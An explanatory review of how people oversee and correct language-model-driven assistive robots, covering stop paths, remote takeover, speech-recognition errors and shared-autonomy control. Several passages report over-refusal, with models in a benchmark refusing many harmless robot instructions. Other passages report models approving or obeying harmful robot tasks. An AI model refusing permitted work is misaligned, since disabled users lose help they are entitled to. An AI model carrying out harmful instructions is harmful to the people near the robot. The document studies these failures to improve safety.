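# Human oversight and correction of language-driven assistive robots

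## The robots, their users and the points where a person can step in

An assistive robot physically helps a person with a disability, for instance by lifting a spoon to the mouth, fetching a bottle from the kitchen or scratching an itch. Until recently, the person usually steered the robot by joystick, button or head movement. Developers now also connect these robots to AI language models, which turn a request in everyday words into a robot command, so that somebody who can barely move a finger can ask for a drink. If the model misinterprets the request, the arm makes the wrong movement, often within centimeters of a person who cannot push it away. Human oversight here means the ways the user, or a trained person elsewhere, can catch such a mistake and then change the movement, stop it or take over control.

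### The users and what they want done

The user is the person with the disability, who both instructs the robot and receives its help. Many users have a spinal cord injury, which can paralyze the body below the injury but leave the voice intact. Others have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, including those used for speech. Others have had a stroke or grown frail with age. Their remaining abilities vary widely: some can move their head, others can only speak, and others can only click, according to the robotics researcher Akhil Padmanabha in a Medical Xpress article (2024).

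Henry Evans lost the use of his limbs and his voice to a brain-stem stroke and has tested robots at home for about 15 years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Researchers Learn Much From In-Home Test of Adaptive Robot Interface*. He helps to develop a robot made by the Californian company Hello Robot, and writes on its page *People Stories / Henry and Jane* that before he had a robot he had to call a caregiver even for an itch. Keith, another Hello Robot tester, injured his spinal cord in a racing crash in 2021 and can move his neck, his head and, a little, his shoulders. His wishes, listed in Hello Robot's *People Stories / Keith*, include eating unaided, picking things off the floor and adjusting his reading glasses.

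*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) notes that fetching everyday objects ranks among the highest priorities in research with physically disabled people. But users also want to do things for and with others, such as carrying a caregiver's laundry, playing poker, or playing indoor basketball with a grandchild (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024, *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*).

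### Three kinds of robot, and what is in homes now

The feeding arm is the simplest of these machines. *Obi Dining Robot Helps Disabled People Feed Themselves* (Crowe, 2016) describes Obi, which stands on the table, scoops food from one of four bowls and brings the spoon to the diner's mouth. According to Wright State University, diners control it with buttons, or with a switch if they cannot use their hands. A student there told the university that she no longer had to worry about guiding the spoon.

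A wheelchair-mounted arm travels with its user and can do more than one job. Nanavati and colleagues turned one, a Kinova JACO, into a feeding arm by adding a fork and a force sensor. It runs on the wheelchair's power.

A mobile manipulator is a wheeled base with an arm, and it can leave the user's side and come back. Hello Robot's Stretch, a pole on wheels with a telescoping arm and a gripper, appears often in this field. The current version, Stretch 4, is 160 cm tall, weighs 46 kg, reaches 55 cm, not counting the wrist, and lifts 2.5 kg with the arm extended, according to Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4*.

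In mid-2026, such a robot at home was still closer to a pilot project than to a household product. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a visit to Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire, who live with a Stretch 4 that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting with federal research money. Brian has a brain injury and dementia, and Brenda uses a motorized wheelchair. Several times a day, the robot rolls out of the hallway to ask a question, such as a yes-or-no question about whether Brian wants to exercise now. The care protocol on their wall consists of exercise instructions, reminders about meals, medicine and the evening routine, and washing prompts that start once he has entered the bathroom. The robot's gripper can hold out a bottle for someone to drink through a straw, but nothing in the protocol requires the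 gripper.

Evans and Keith do use the arm, but with unusual support. *Robots for Humanity*, by Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues, reports a deployment in which researchers and an occupational therapist put an earlier Stretch into Evans's home. Keith can now pick up a drink and have it at his leisure, but his is close to a best case because he bought his robot after long collaboration with Hello Robot's staff and now works with them as a tester. Stretch 4 costs $29,950, and the company does not yet sell it for individual use. Its *Stretch Assist* offers a small number of people a home trial with its engineers and therapist.

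The manufacturer's rules are stricter than the practice in Durham. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* limits the robot to research in controlled indoor spaces, warns that it is not certified for consumer use at home, and forbids running it unless an experienced user is present and attentive. Brenda Marquis told O'Brien that she now leaves her husband with the robot while she buys groceries. This may be a reasonable risk with a machine that gives reminders, but it would be harder to justify if an arm were bringing a cup to his face.

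### Why a joystick is slow and what speech offers

Closing a gripper around a cup requires setting seven quantities: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for the opening of its fingers. An ordinary joystick sets two at a time, so the interface divides the work into at least four modes, and the user has to keep switching between them to steer the gripper to the cup, turn the wrist and close the fingers. Someone whose only reliable input is a single axis needs seven modes. Such limited control is common. In one project by Nanavati and colleagues, most of the people interviewed and observed at home could control only one or two degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), and Evans says in IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026) that his own limit is one or two joints at a time. Shared autonomy, in which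 software computes the movement from both the person's input and the robot's own plan, reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it.

Speech lets the user name a goal and leave control of each axis of motion to the robot. Older voice interfaces accept only a few set commands. *A Multimodal Data Collection Framework for Dialogue-Driven Assistive Robotics to Clarify Ambiguities* (Liu, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) lists them with joysticks and touchscreens as interfaces that burden users mentally and physically. With a language model, the user doesn't have to memorize commands and can phrase a request much as they would to a human aide.

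Controlling a robot through language does not help everyone equally. Nanavati and colleagues learned from long work with a few people that a user's vocal strength can vary from day to day. Speech software becomes less accurate when the user's voice is weaker. Evans cannot speak at all. He types about 15 words a minute, so the eight words "bring the cup up so I can drink" would take him roughly half a minute, which may still be better than switching between seven control modes.

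### One request, from the microphone to the mouth

Xiao and Cossovich use that sentence to explain VoiceGuard, their prototype of a voice-controlled arm beside a wheelchair tray. It is a useful example for following the steps from the spoken request to the arm's handling of the cup.

The microphone picks up caregivers and visitors as easily as the user. In VoiceGuard, a laptop streams audio to a language model on a remote server only after it detects the wake phrase "Hey Rudi". Many systems convert speech to text before passing it on, but VoiceGuard's model takes the audio directly, which removes transcription as a source of error on short commands.

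The interpretation comes next. It is the robot's reading of the instruction, in a form that a person or a program can check before anything moves. Here it is a small record that Xiao and Cossovich call a packet. The model enters the cup as the target and a position at the mouth as the destination, along with the routine to run, the checks to pass and a transcript for later inspection. The user never mentioned the mouth, so the model had to infer it from "so I can drink". Guesses of this kind are usually right but occasionally wrong.

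The plan in this prototype is short because one trained routine covers the whole delivery. Before the routine starts, a program with fixed rules checks the packet. Among other things, it confirms that the target is unambiguous and visible, that a routine for the task exists, and that speed and reach stay within set limits.

The arm then moves under the control of the routine, a vision-language-action model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Xiao and Cossovich trained each routine on 50 demonstrations that people had recorded by teleoperation, which means controlling the arm directly through a device. The user's sentence does not specify how close the cup should come or at what angle, so the demonstrations largely determine both, whether or not they suit this particular drinker.

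The last point where a person can step in is when the robot touches the body. Many robots that work near people detect a collision from the torque in their joints or the current in their motors, and limit the force they apply. Stretch does this too, which matters because its vertical lift could in theory push with more than 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kg. But these protections react only to force, so they cannot distinguish a cup that the user wants at the lips from one that has arrived too early.

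The language model can only call functions from a fixed list and fill in their arguments, so its output is a few words that a program can accept or reject. The vision-language-action model outputs short bursts of movement and no text, so nobody can read which cup it is heading for. If Xiao and Cossovich had given it the user's sentence directly, the first sign of a misunderstanding would have been the arm moving in the wrong direction. Instead, they send it only the standard instruction on which they trained it. This limits the range of tasks, because each routine covers one object and one destination. Users can phrase a request freely, but the robot can only do what somebody has trained it to do in advance.

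A correct packet does not guarantee a correct movement. In the first tests, VoiceGuard correctly handled 55 of 60 spoken commands, including vague ones that should prompt a question and remarks to other people that it should ignore. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most of the failures were missed grasps, and success varied with the lighting and background. One of the developers spoke all 60 commands and lab members ran the tests, so the results show that the parts work together but give little indication of how well the system would work for a user with a weak voice in a dim bedroom.

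### Four points where a person can step in

A person can first step in before the arm moves, when the robot has recorded its interpretation of the command but not acted on it. The user can confirm the interpretation, reject it or answer a clarifying question, which the robot asks when it cannot determine what the user meant. If the user says "Bring that", for example, VoiceGuard asks for the name of the object. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a participant who wanted to go outside was asked whether the robot should open the door, and said yes. A mistake caught at this stage only delays the task by a few seconds.

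The user can still correct the arm once it is moving. A correction is anything the user says or does to change the robot's interpretation or movement, such as saying "a bit lower" or nudging a joystick. Corrections need a route to the arm that works while it is moving, and many designs lack one. VoiceGuard, for example, passes only two spoken commands straight to the moving arm, "stop" and "pause", and neither lets the user adjust the height of the cup.

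Stopping has to work even when the rest of the system has failed. The stop path is the chain of parts between a stop signal and the arm standing still. In VoiceGuard, it bypasses the packet, the network and both models. A detector on the laptop listens continuously and signals the arm's controller directly. The arm halted in all 20 tests, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. Evans would take about four seconds to type "stop", so a user like him needs a different signal. He told IEEE Spectrum that the emergency stop "gets used surprisingly often" in his home. A stop also leaves a wheeled robot frozen in place, possibly with a full cup in front of somebody's face.

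Somebody then has to move the arm away, and if the user cannot, a remote operator may. This is a trained person elsewhere who sees through the robot's cameras and can teleoperate it. The takeover is the period in which the operator, rather than the robot's software, controls the movement. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well this can work, because a researcher in the next room controlled their talking robot, wearing a virtual-reality headset and seeing only what the robot's two cameras showed. After more than 30 hours of training, this operator completed 53 of 66 attempts at five household tasks without a drop, a collision or undue force. The operator succeeded in nine of 11 attempts to bring a drink to the mouth, but in only four of nine attempts to throw trash into a bin outside the cameras' view. A remote operator is therefore a real but fallible safeguard. The five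 participants were also young, had no experience of assistive technology and could presumably have leaned out of the way.

### Why factory safeguards do not carry over

Factories protect people from robot arms largely by distance. Fences keep workers out while the arm moves, a worker who sees trouble can step back, and a certified emergency stop is within reach. An assistive arm has to come to the user's body to be useful, and the user cannot step back from it. The stop button on Stretch is on the robot's head, out of reach for most of its intended users, and Hello Robot warns that the button is "not equivalent" to an industrial emergency stop and carries no safety guarantee.

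The safety guide in effect requires a second person beside the robot with a hand on the button. That works in a laboratory, but at home it defeats much of the purpose, since the people in Nanavati and colleagues' home study wanted time alone, without a caregiver in the room. They also distrusted fully autonomous robots and wanted to stay in control at all times. Any arrangement that meets both wishes has to let users control the robot themselves, by hand, voice or eyelid movement, with outside help on call.

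Assistive robots also differ from factory robots in who has authority over the task. A factory worker's safety matters to the design of the robot cell, but the employer decides where the robot puts the part. With an assistive robot, the person at risk is also the person whose wishes define the task. A movement can be safe and still wrong because the user wanted the other cup or was not thirsty yet. A caregiver or remote operator cannot tell by looking at the scene whether the cup should come closer. Only the user knows that, and she may be limited to a click to say so.

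## Finding out how an instruction can go wrong

A design team needs to know how its own robot can fail before it can decide who should step in and when. One practical way to find out is to take a few requests that users actually make, follow each from the microphone to the end of the movement, and list how each step could fail. The table below does this for a robot that fetches drinks. A team with a different robot can keep the rows and replace the examples.

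| Stage | Example | How the failure shows | Who can notice it | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the words | The robot hears "cup" as "cap" | It does nothing, or goes for the wrong object | The user, if the robot repeats or displays the words; a caregiver who knows the user's speech | Confirmation before moving; the user repeats the word or picks from a list |
| Deciding who was addressed | The user tells a caregiver "do it again" | The arm starts without a request | The user and the caregiver | A stop; a wake phrase for each command |
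| Finding the object | "Bring the cup", with two cups in the room or none | The robot fetches the wrong cup or searches in vain | Software, if the camera sees both cups; otherwise the user | A clarifying question |
| Setting an amount | "A bit more" | The arm moves too far, or changes the wrong thing | The user | A correction during the movement |
| Changing a running plan | "No, the blue one", with the red cup already in the gripper | The arm finishes the old plan or repeats a step | The user; anyone who can read the new plan | A pause, then confirmation of the new plan |
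| Judging the request | "Bring my tea", just after it has boiled | Nothing looks wrong until the tea reaches the lips | A caregiver; a temperature sensor | A fixed safety rule; a warning and a question |
| Moving | The cup slips in front of the user | A spill, an empty gripper | The user; an operator who is watching; a gripper sensor | A stop, then takeover |
| Checking the result | The cup slips in the kitchen and the robot drives on | It arrives with an empty gripper and reports success | At first only a sensor or an operator | A check of the grip before driving; takeover |

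The fourth column deserves the most work, because a failure can't be repaired until someone notices it. If a team can't name anyone who would notice the failure in a given row, the robot needs another sensor, a display or an extra check. The answer also depends on the user, since someone lying flat may not see the gripper.

Several of the failures in the table can lead a robot to bring the wrong cup. Repeating the instruction may help if the robot misheard a word, but not if it heard correctly and there are two cups. To tell which failure occurred, a team has to record the words, the robot's interpretation and its movement separately.

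### Misheard words

Dysarthria is speech impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles. ALS, stroke, cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease can cause it, so it is common among the people these robots are for. Researchers usually score speech recognizers by word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate is routinely below 5% on typical speech, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025).

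How accurately systems recognize dysarthric speech depends heavily on the speaker. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 systems on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large collection of impaired speech. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR, got 7% of words wrong for speakers with Parkinson's disease, 18% for ALS, 23% for Down syndrome and 33% for cerebral palsy. An error rate of 33% means getting two or three of the eight words in "bring the cup up so I can drink" wrong on average. Severity matters even more than diagnosis. The error rate was 4% for speech that clinicians had rated as normal, 36% at the third of five severity levels and 74% at the fifth, though only ten recordings were that severe.

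Feeding the audio straight to a language model, as VoiceGuard does, doesn't avoid the problem. The best model of that kind in the comparison had an error rate of 13.8% over all recordings, against 13.4% for Qwen3-ASR. Such models also sometimes invent text. Voxtral-Small did this least, but it still made more errors than there were words in the sentence in 2.6% of recordings. That share rose to 8.3% when Moure and colleagues added a clinical profile of the speaker to the prompt. Invented text is worse for a robot than garbled text because it may form a valid command that nobody gave, whereas garbled text usually matches no command the robot knows.

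Further training on impaired speech (fine-tuning) makes speech recognizers much more accurate, especially for the speakers they understand worst. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) measured errors by character rather than by word. For the 26 speakers whom an off-the-shelf recognizer understood worst, fine-tuning cut the error rate from 52% to a still high 31% on sentences that were not in the training data.

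The model recognized familiar sentences much more accurately. For speakers new to the model, the error rate was 2.6% on sentences that other people had said in training and 6.4% on new sentences. When the same person had already recorded the sentence, the error rate fell to 0.75%. Part of the difference arises because the repeated sentences were often short commands. It still seems sensible to record each user saying the dozen most important commands, although Nguyen and colleagues call the value of personal recordings a hypothesis. A team that tests with the sentences it trained on will overestimate how well its robot recognizes speech.

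Building a personal model does not always require a research laboratory. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, used consumer hardware to fine-tune OpenAI's Whisper recognizer on a few hundred recordings of his own voice. The word error rate on 100 new utterances fell from 30% to 12%, though this result comes from a single, technically skilled speaker. Condado's family and co-author understand him with little trouble, but most strangers do not. A remote operator who has never met the user may therefore be no better than the software at spotting a misheard instruction, even after listening to the recording.

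Slow or interrupted speech causes a related failure. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) describes sessions with five people with dementia, some of whom paused while speaking. If a speech recognizer treats a pause as the end of a sentence, the robot receives only part of the instruction. For example, if someone says "bring the cup" and pauses before adding "after you've rinsed it", the robot may bring the cup without rinsing it.

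Software can guess what a misheard word should have been by comparing it, by sound or spelling, with a list of known commands. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) covers this method for a children's programming tool, where a wrong guess does little harm. With a robot, a wrong guess can cause a wrong movement, when simply not understanding the command would have been harmless. It would be safer for the robot to offer the user the nearest match and wait for an answer.

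### What dictation and typing do to a request

Even when the recognizer gets the words right, the language model may receive different ones, because many dictation tools now pass the transcript through a second AI model that tidies it. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, measured how much such changes worsen a model's answers. They altered written questions in arithmetic, programming and general knowledge to imitate spoken or mistyped input, then compared five language models' answers to the altered and clean versions.

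Compressing a spoken question into concise textbook form did the most harm, reducing accuracy by 24% relative to the clean version. Some of that loss came from rewrites that changed the question, but accuracy still fell by 15% when the question stayed the same. Leaving the question in a conversational style reduced accuracy by 7%. Adding hesitations such as "um" to clean text lowered accuracy somewhat, but deleting them from a spoken transcript did not improve it. Typing errors reduced accuracy by 3% on average, and the models handled them well until roughly one word in eight contained a mistake.

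The study used simulated transcripts and fairly small models, and involved no robots. The losses may differ in size on a robot, particularly because speaking was no worse than typing on multiple-choice questions. Choosing one of VoiceGuard's fixed routines resembles multiple choice, while composing a new plan is closer to the arithmetic and programming tasks, where speech did reduce performance more. Hu and colleagues advise developers not to restructure what the user said, which is easy to follow on a robot. The robot should also show the user the text that the language model actually received, since a tidy sentence on the screen can hide a missing word.

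### Speech meant for somebody else

An assistive robot is often in a room where people talk to each other, and it can mistake their conversation for a command. Requiring a wake phrase helps, but the problem returns once the robot is listening. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) presents software that decides whether speech is meant for a device. The paper gives the example of a user who addresses the device, then turns to another person and says "do it again", which the software may pass on as a command. With a television on, the software's rate of false triggers rose from 2.1% to 7.8%, mostly because characters on screen asked questions.

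People without disabilities can largely use their voice, posture and gaze to show whether they are addressing a robot. In the conversations analyzed in *Everything Counts* (2025), a man speaking to a robot raised his voice, slowed down, leaned forward and looked at it, and he and his companion shaped their asides so that the robot would not respond. A user with a weak voice and a fixed posture can give few of these signals. Cameras that detect a face turned toward the robot can help filter out speech from a television. However, the detector in *Initiation of Interaction Detection Framework using a Nonverbal Cue for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) made errors when the speaker was quiet or when the camera missed the front of the face, both of which are likely when the user is lying in bed.

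The user and the caregiver will usually notice a false start, because the arm moves when nobody asked it to. The opposite error, in which the robot mistakes a real request for background talk and ignores it, is harder to see from outside, because the robot's status looks the same to an operator as when nobody has made a request.

### Missing objects and relative words

An instruction that refers to "the cup" is clear only if there is one cup. If the camera detects two, software can recognize the ambiguity and ask which one the user means. But if one of them is hidden behind a cereal box, the software detects no ambiguity, and only the user knows there is a second cup. A missing cup can cause the same problem if the robot picks the nearest object that resembles one.

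Relative words don't specify a quantity. To act on "faster", a robot needs a current speed, an amount to add and an upper limit. "A bit more" also leaves unclear what should increase. During a meal, it could mean more food on the spoon or the spoon further into the mouth. Whether the robot can obey depends on its list of possible actions. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated household robot actions such as finding, picking up, placing and pouring, none of which takes a speed or a distance. A language model limited to such actions can respond to "faster" only by refusing or by picking an action the user did not ask for. Teams should check for this limitation before they conclude that the model misunderstood the instruction.

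### Instructions given while a plan is running

Stoyanchev and colleagues built their robot mainly to study interruptions, and presented the work at the 2026 International Workshop on Spoken Dialogue Systems Technology (IWSDS). Four of the researchers, acting as users, typed 484 instructions to the robot, which moved around a virtual home. A language model turned each instruction into a sequence of actions, and the user then confirmed the sequence or typed the correct one. The team later tested two other models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and the much smaller open model Qwen3-4B, on the same instructions. A plan counted as correct only if every action and object matched, including which of two potatoes the robot should take.

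With five similar examples in the prompt, gpt-5-mini got 67% of the plans right and Qwen3-4B got 59%. Instructions given in the middle of a plan were harder. The table shows results with ten examples.

| When the user gave the instruction | Number | gpt-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the robot had successfully finished a plan | 246 | 74% | 71% |
| After a plan had ended with a failed action | 37 | 78% | 60% |
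| During a plan, after a successful action | 39 | 50% | 50% |
| During a plan, after a failed action | 38 | 42% | 30% |

The drop seems to come from the unfinished plan rather than from failure alone, since gpt-5-mini did well after a failed action when nothing remained to be done. In one exchange the robot was already holding an egg when the user typed "actually take it to the pot", and the model in use at the time planned to pick the egg up again. A real arm following such a plan might open its gripper first.

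Some of the gap may come from how the team made its answer key. For most ordinary instructions, the correct answer was the plan that GPT-4.1 had proposed and the user had accepted, whereas people checked every answer in the two mid-plan groups. Another OpenAI model might match GPT-4.1's habits more easily. The groups are also small, and larger models would probably score higher. But interrupting was easier in the simulation than in a real kitchen, because the simulation paused after each action and users didn't have to speak while a robot arm was approaching.

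The model did considerably better when the team let it write only the new steps, followed by a marker meaning "continue from where you stopped", rather than the whole remaining plan. Ordinary software filled in the rest. For interruptions after a successful action, this change raised gpt-5-mini's score from 24% to 50%.

When the researchers rechecked the data, they found that users had also missed some of the model's errors while plans were running. These users were trained and had the proposed plan printed in front of them. An untrained person reading a list of actions while watching an arm will probably miss more, so "the user confirms the plan" is a weaker safeguard in this row of the table than it looks.

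### Instructions the model understands and should refuse

A robot can understand a request perfectly and still do harm by carrying it out. The best-known study of this is *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham. They tested four chatbots available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot running GPT-4, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Llama 2. All four versions are now outdated.

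The researchers tested the chatbots without using a robot. Their prompt described a language model that would control a robot with arms, cameras and a voice. Each chatbot had to fill in a table stating whether each task was acceptable and how difficult it would be, with a short explanation. In a second version of the prompt, the chatbot rated only the difficulty. The 31 harmful tasks included theft, blackmail and intimidation. The researchers ran each prompt once per chatbot.

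HuggingChat rated ten harmful tasks as acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. Wording affected the ratings. All four models rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, without permission. The researchers considered a model unsafe if it approved even one harmful task, following the example of aircraft testing.

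Lindahl (2025) wrote in a Carnegie Mellon news article that robots powered by popular AI models "are currently unsafe" for general use, but the tests were almost two years old by then. The mobility-aid result is still useful because the same instruction can be helpful or harmful depending on the situation. A user who has just been helped into bed may well want her wheelchair in the corner, but following the same instruction from a visitor while she still needs the chair would strand her. A filter that checks only the words cannot tell these cases apart. The robot has to know who is speaking and whether the user agrees, so the problem of weak voices in a busy room applies here too.

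Newer results are better on average but vary widely between models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and had to produce a plan or refuse. Another AI model judged the responses against a code of medical ethics and found violations in 54% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 6% to 98%. The median was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for models whose weights anyone can download, and newer models had fewer violations in both groups. Developers have since replaced even the latest models in the test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

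Designers often run a small downloadable model on the robot, which keeps recordings private and works without a network, but the smaller downloadable models were more likely to obey a harmful instruction. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90% to 85%, and it made one medical model refuse 96% of harmless instructions.

Refusing harmless instructions is also a failure, and a serious one for a user who cannot fetch things herself. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 34% of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46%, while the average was 12%. A team should test its robot with both harmful and harmless requests. The tests should include dangerous requests that no filter for malice would catch, like the boiling tea, because an assistive robot will probably receive many more of those than requests for blackmail.

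### Dropped objects, and who can see them

In the simulated home of Stoyanchev and colleagues, the software registers whether each action succeeded, and the robot stops and asks for help when one fails. A real robot has to infer whether an action succeeded from the position of its fingers, the current in its motors or a camera image. If it doesn't check its grip, it may continue with an empty gripper or keep repeating the same failed attempt.

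How soon somebody notices a failure depends on where the robot is. If the cup slips at the bedside, the user sees it or gets wet. If it slips in the kitchen, a sensor in the gripper could detect the loss at once and an operator could see it through the cameras, but the user learns of it only when the robot comes back. Some failures stay hidden from her until they matter, such as a slow network link that delays her commands. She can also misjudge what she sees, for example by believing that the robot has followed a correction when it has not.

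The operator can also miss failures. The cameras may not cover the whole room, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and they cannot show that a spoon is pressing on a sore gum, which only the user can report. The larger problem is that an operator on call is not watching most of the time. When a team writes "operator" in the fourth column, it should also write down what alerts the operator. If the alert depends on the user, who is in another room and cannot see the kitchen floor, there is still nobody to notice the failure.

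## Dividing control between the user, the robot and a remote operator

After listing the failures, a team has to decide who controls what. Giving somebody a drink involves six decisions: which cup to bring (the goal), how to grasp and present it (the method), which way the arm travels (the path), how fast it moves and how hard it may press, when the cup touches the lips, and when to stop. The user, the robot and a remote operator can divide these decisions between them. The table compares the three on how quickly they can decide, how much effort deciding takes, how well they know the user's wishes and what they can see.

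| Decision | User | Robot | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Knows the answer and can give it in a few words or clicks; may not see into the next room | Guesses quickly and without effort for the user; sees only what its cameras show | Has to ask the user; can help to find an object on camera |
| Method | Knows her habits, such as using a straw; choosing every time is tiring | Fast with familiar objects; knows only the habits somebody has stored | Judges awkward objects well on camera; doesn't know her habits |
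| Path | Slow and tiring by joystick; distances are hard to judge from a fixed seat | Fast and effortless for the user; avoids only the obstacles it detects | Slower than the robot, but spares the user the work; has blind spots |
| Speed and force | Knows what feels comfortable; may react too slowly to adjust it | Measures force and reacts in a fraction of a second; doesn't know what hurts | Can see a spill coming; usually can't feel the force; the network adds delay |
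| Moment of contact | Knows when she is ready; one small signal is enough | Can detect an open mouth, but may mistake talking for readiness | Sees the face only if a camera does; has to guess whether she is ready |
| Stop | Feels pain or discomfort first; may signal slowly | Fastest when a sensor detects the problem; misses discomfort | Can see hazards behind the user; slow if not already watching |

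The user knows her own wishes best, but she may be unable to carry them out. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a participant who had access to a robot arm with no automation. He estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit with the arm and bring it to his mouth. Trials with the study's feeding robot, which planned its own movements, averaged 1.5 minutes. His figure is only an estimate, but the gap is so large that it makes little sense to have him steer the arm himself.

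The remote operator isn't clearly the best choice in any row of the table while things are going well. Operators are more useful when something unexpected happens, because they can recognize a strange situation and put in effort that the user can't spare. If the robot needs an operator for every sip, the user still depends on a human caregiver, who is now working over a video link.

### Blending two commands into one movement

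The user and the robot can also control the same movement at the same time. Many shared autonomy systems do this with one formula, which Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, describe:

u = (1 − α)u_user + αu_robot

Here u is the velocity sent to the gripper, u_user is the user's command, and u_robot is the velocity the robot's software planned. The number α is the robot's share of control. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the robot does.

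Suppose the user commands 0.10 m/s to the right with the joystick, while the robot plans to move forward at the same speed. With α = 0.3, the gripper moves right at 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 m/s and forward at 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 m/s. It travels about 23 degrees away from the user's direction at a combined speed of 0.076 m/s, which is slower than either command because averaging two different directions cancels part of the motion. Collier and her co-authors avoid the slowdown by blending only the direction and letting the joystick set the speed.

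This help works well if the cup is ahead and to the right and the user's aim is slightly off, but badly if the robot has inferred the wrong goal. Suppose the user wants the water on her right, but the software has picked the hot tea straight ahead, and α is 0.8. The same two commands now produce 0.02 m/s to the right and 0.08 m/s forward. After three seconds, the gripper is 24 cm closer to the tea and has moved only 6 cm toward the water, although she pushed right the whole time.

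To cancel the forward motion by steering, she would have to command 0.40 m/s backward, four times the joystick's limit in this example. At α = 0.5, a full push backward would only hold the arm still, so she couldn't also move it right. If the user and the robot have the same top speed, the user can't overrule the robot by steering once α is above 0.5.

Letting go of the joystick doesn't help either, because the formula still sends the gripper forward at 0.08 m/s without her input. In Collier and colleagues' system, the robot moves only while the user is operating the joystick, so releasing it halts the arm. This is a sensible addition for most users, though someone with spasms may not be able to release a joystick at will.

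Many systems raise α as the software becomes more confident about the goal. This protects the user only if the software is less confident when its guess is wrong. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* warns that users can feel disempowered and vulnerable when a robot misinterprets their goal.

### Blending at home, with some joints reserved for the user

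In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues tested a blended system for a week with Henry Evans, who cannot speak and is almost completely paralyzed. He wore a motion sensor on a chin strap and controlled a Stretch robot by nodding and turning his head. He clicked a mouse button to switch between driving the base, moving the arm and operating the wrist and gripper.

For grasping, Evans could turn on a function called Driver Assistance. A vision model finds objects that match a written description, and the software assumes he wants the nearest one. It gives each object a score of 1/(1 + 5d), where d is its distance from the gripper in meters, and sets α to the difference between the two best scores. If the tea is 20 cm away and the water 30 cm, the scores are 0.50 and 0.40, so α is only 0.10. If the gripper then moves to 5 cm from the tea while the water stays 30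 cm away, α rises to 0.40. As the arm moves toward the guessed object, α rises even if the guess is wrong.

The design limits the damage in other ways. The software adds its command to Evans's instead of replacing part of it, so his input keeps its full strength. On whichever joint he is moving, the software cuts its own contribution to a fifth. It can turn the robot and raise or lower the arm to line the gripper up with an object, but it can't extend the arm, drive the base or rotate the wrist. If it picks the wrong cup, the arm points at that cup but doesn't reach for it unless Evans extends the arm.

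Evans completed all 17 planned tasks during the week, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset the robot or the room. He did one long task every day, pushing a blanket down, wiping his face with a tissue and throwing the tissue away. By the seventh day it took him 47% less time than on the first.

Padmanabha and colleagues had Evans do three tasks with and without Driver Assistance. Assistance cut the time to fetch a drink can from about 3 meters away, a distance at which he found depth hard to judge, by 7 minutes 45 seconds (70%). It cut the time to remove a soiled towel by 46%. Clearing up two cups took equally long with and without assistance, but he knocked one over without it. He reported much less mental demand with assistance and still felt in control. How much time assistance saves is uncertain, because Evans is an expert user who did each task only once in each condition,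 and the researchers themselves typed in the object descriptions.

Using head movements as commands also caused unintended motion during the week. The robot sometimes moved when Evans had a spasm or looked around the room without first switching to idle mode. When his legs shook, the sensor's reading of his head position could drift, and he could not tell until the robot moved.

### Switching control instead of blending it

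A different approach lets either the user or the robot control the movement, but never both at once. The difficulty is choosing when to switch. *CASPER*, which Liu, Shah and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning, describes a system that asks the user before switching.

While the user steers a two-armed mobile robot, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) uses the camera picture to list plausible next actions, such as picking up the red toy. It then selects the one that best fits the recent movement. The software runs this selection several times in parallel, and the robot offers help only if enough of the answers agree. It asks aloud whether the user wants, say, the screwdriver picked up. If the user presses a key for yes, the robot performs the action and then hands control back. If the answer is no, the user continues steering.

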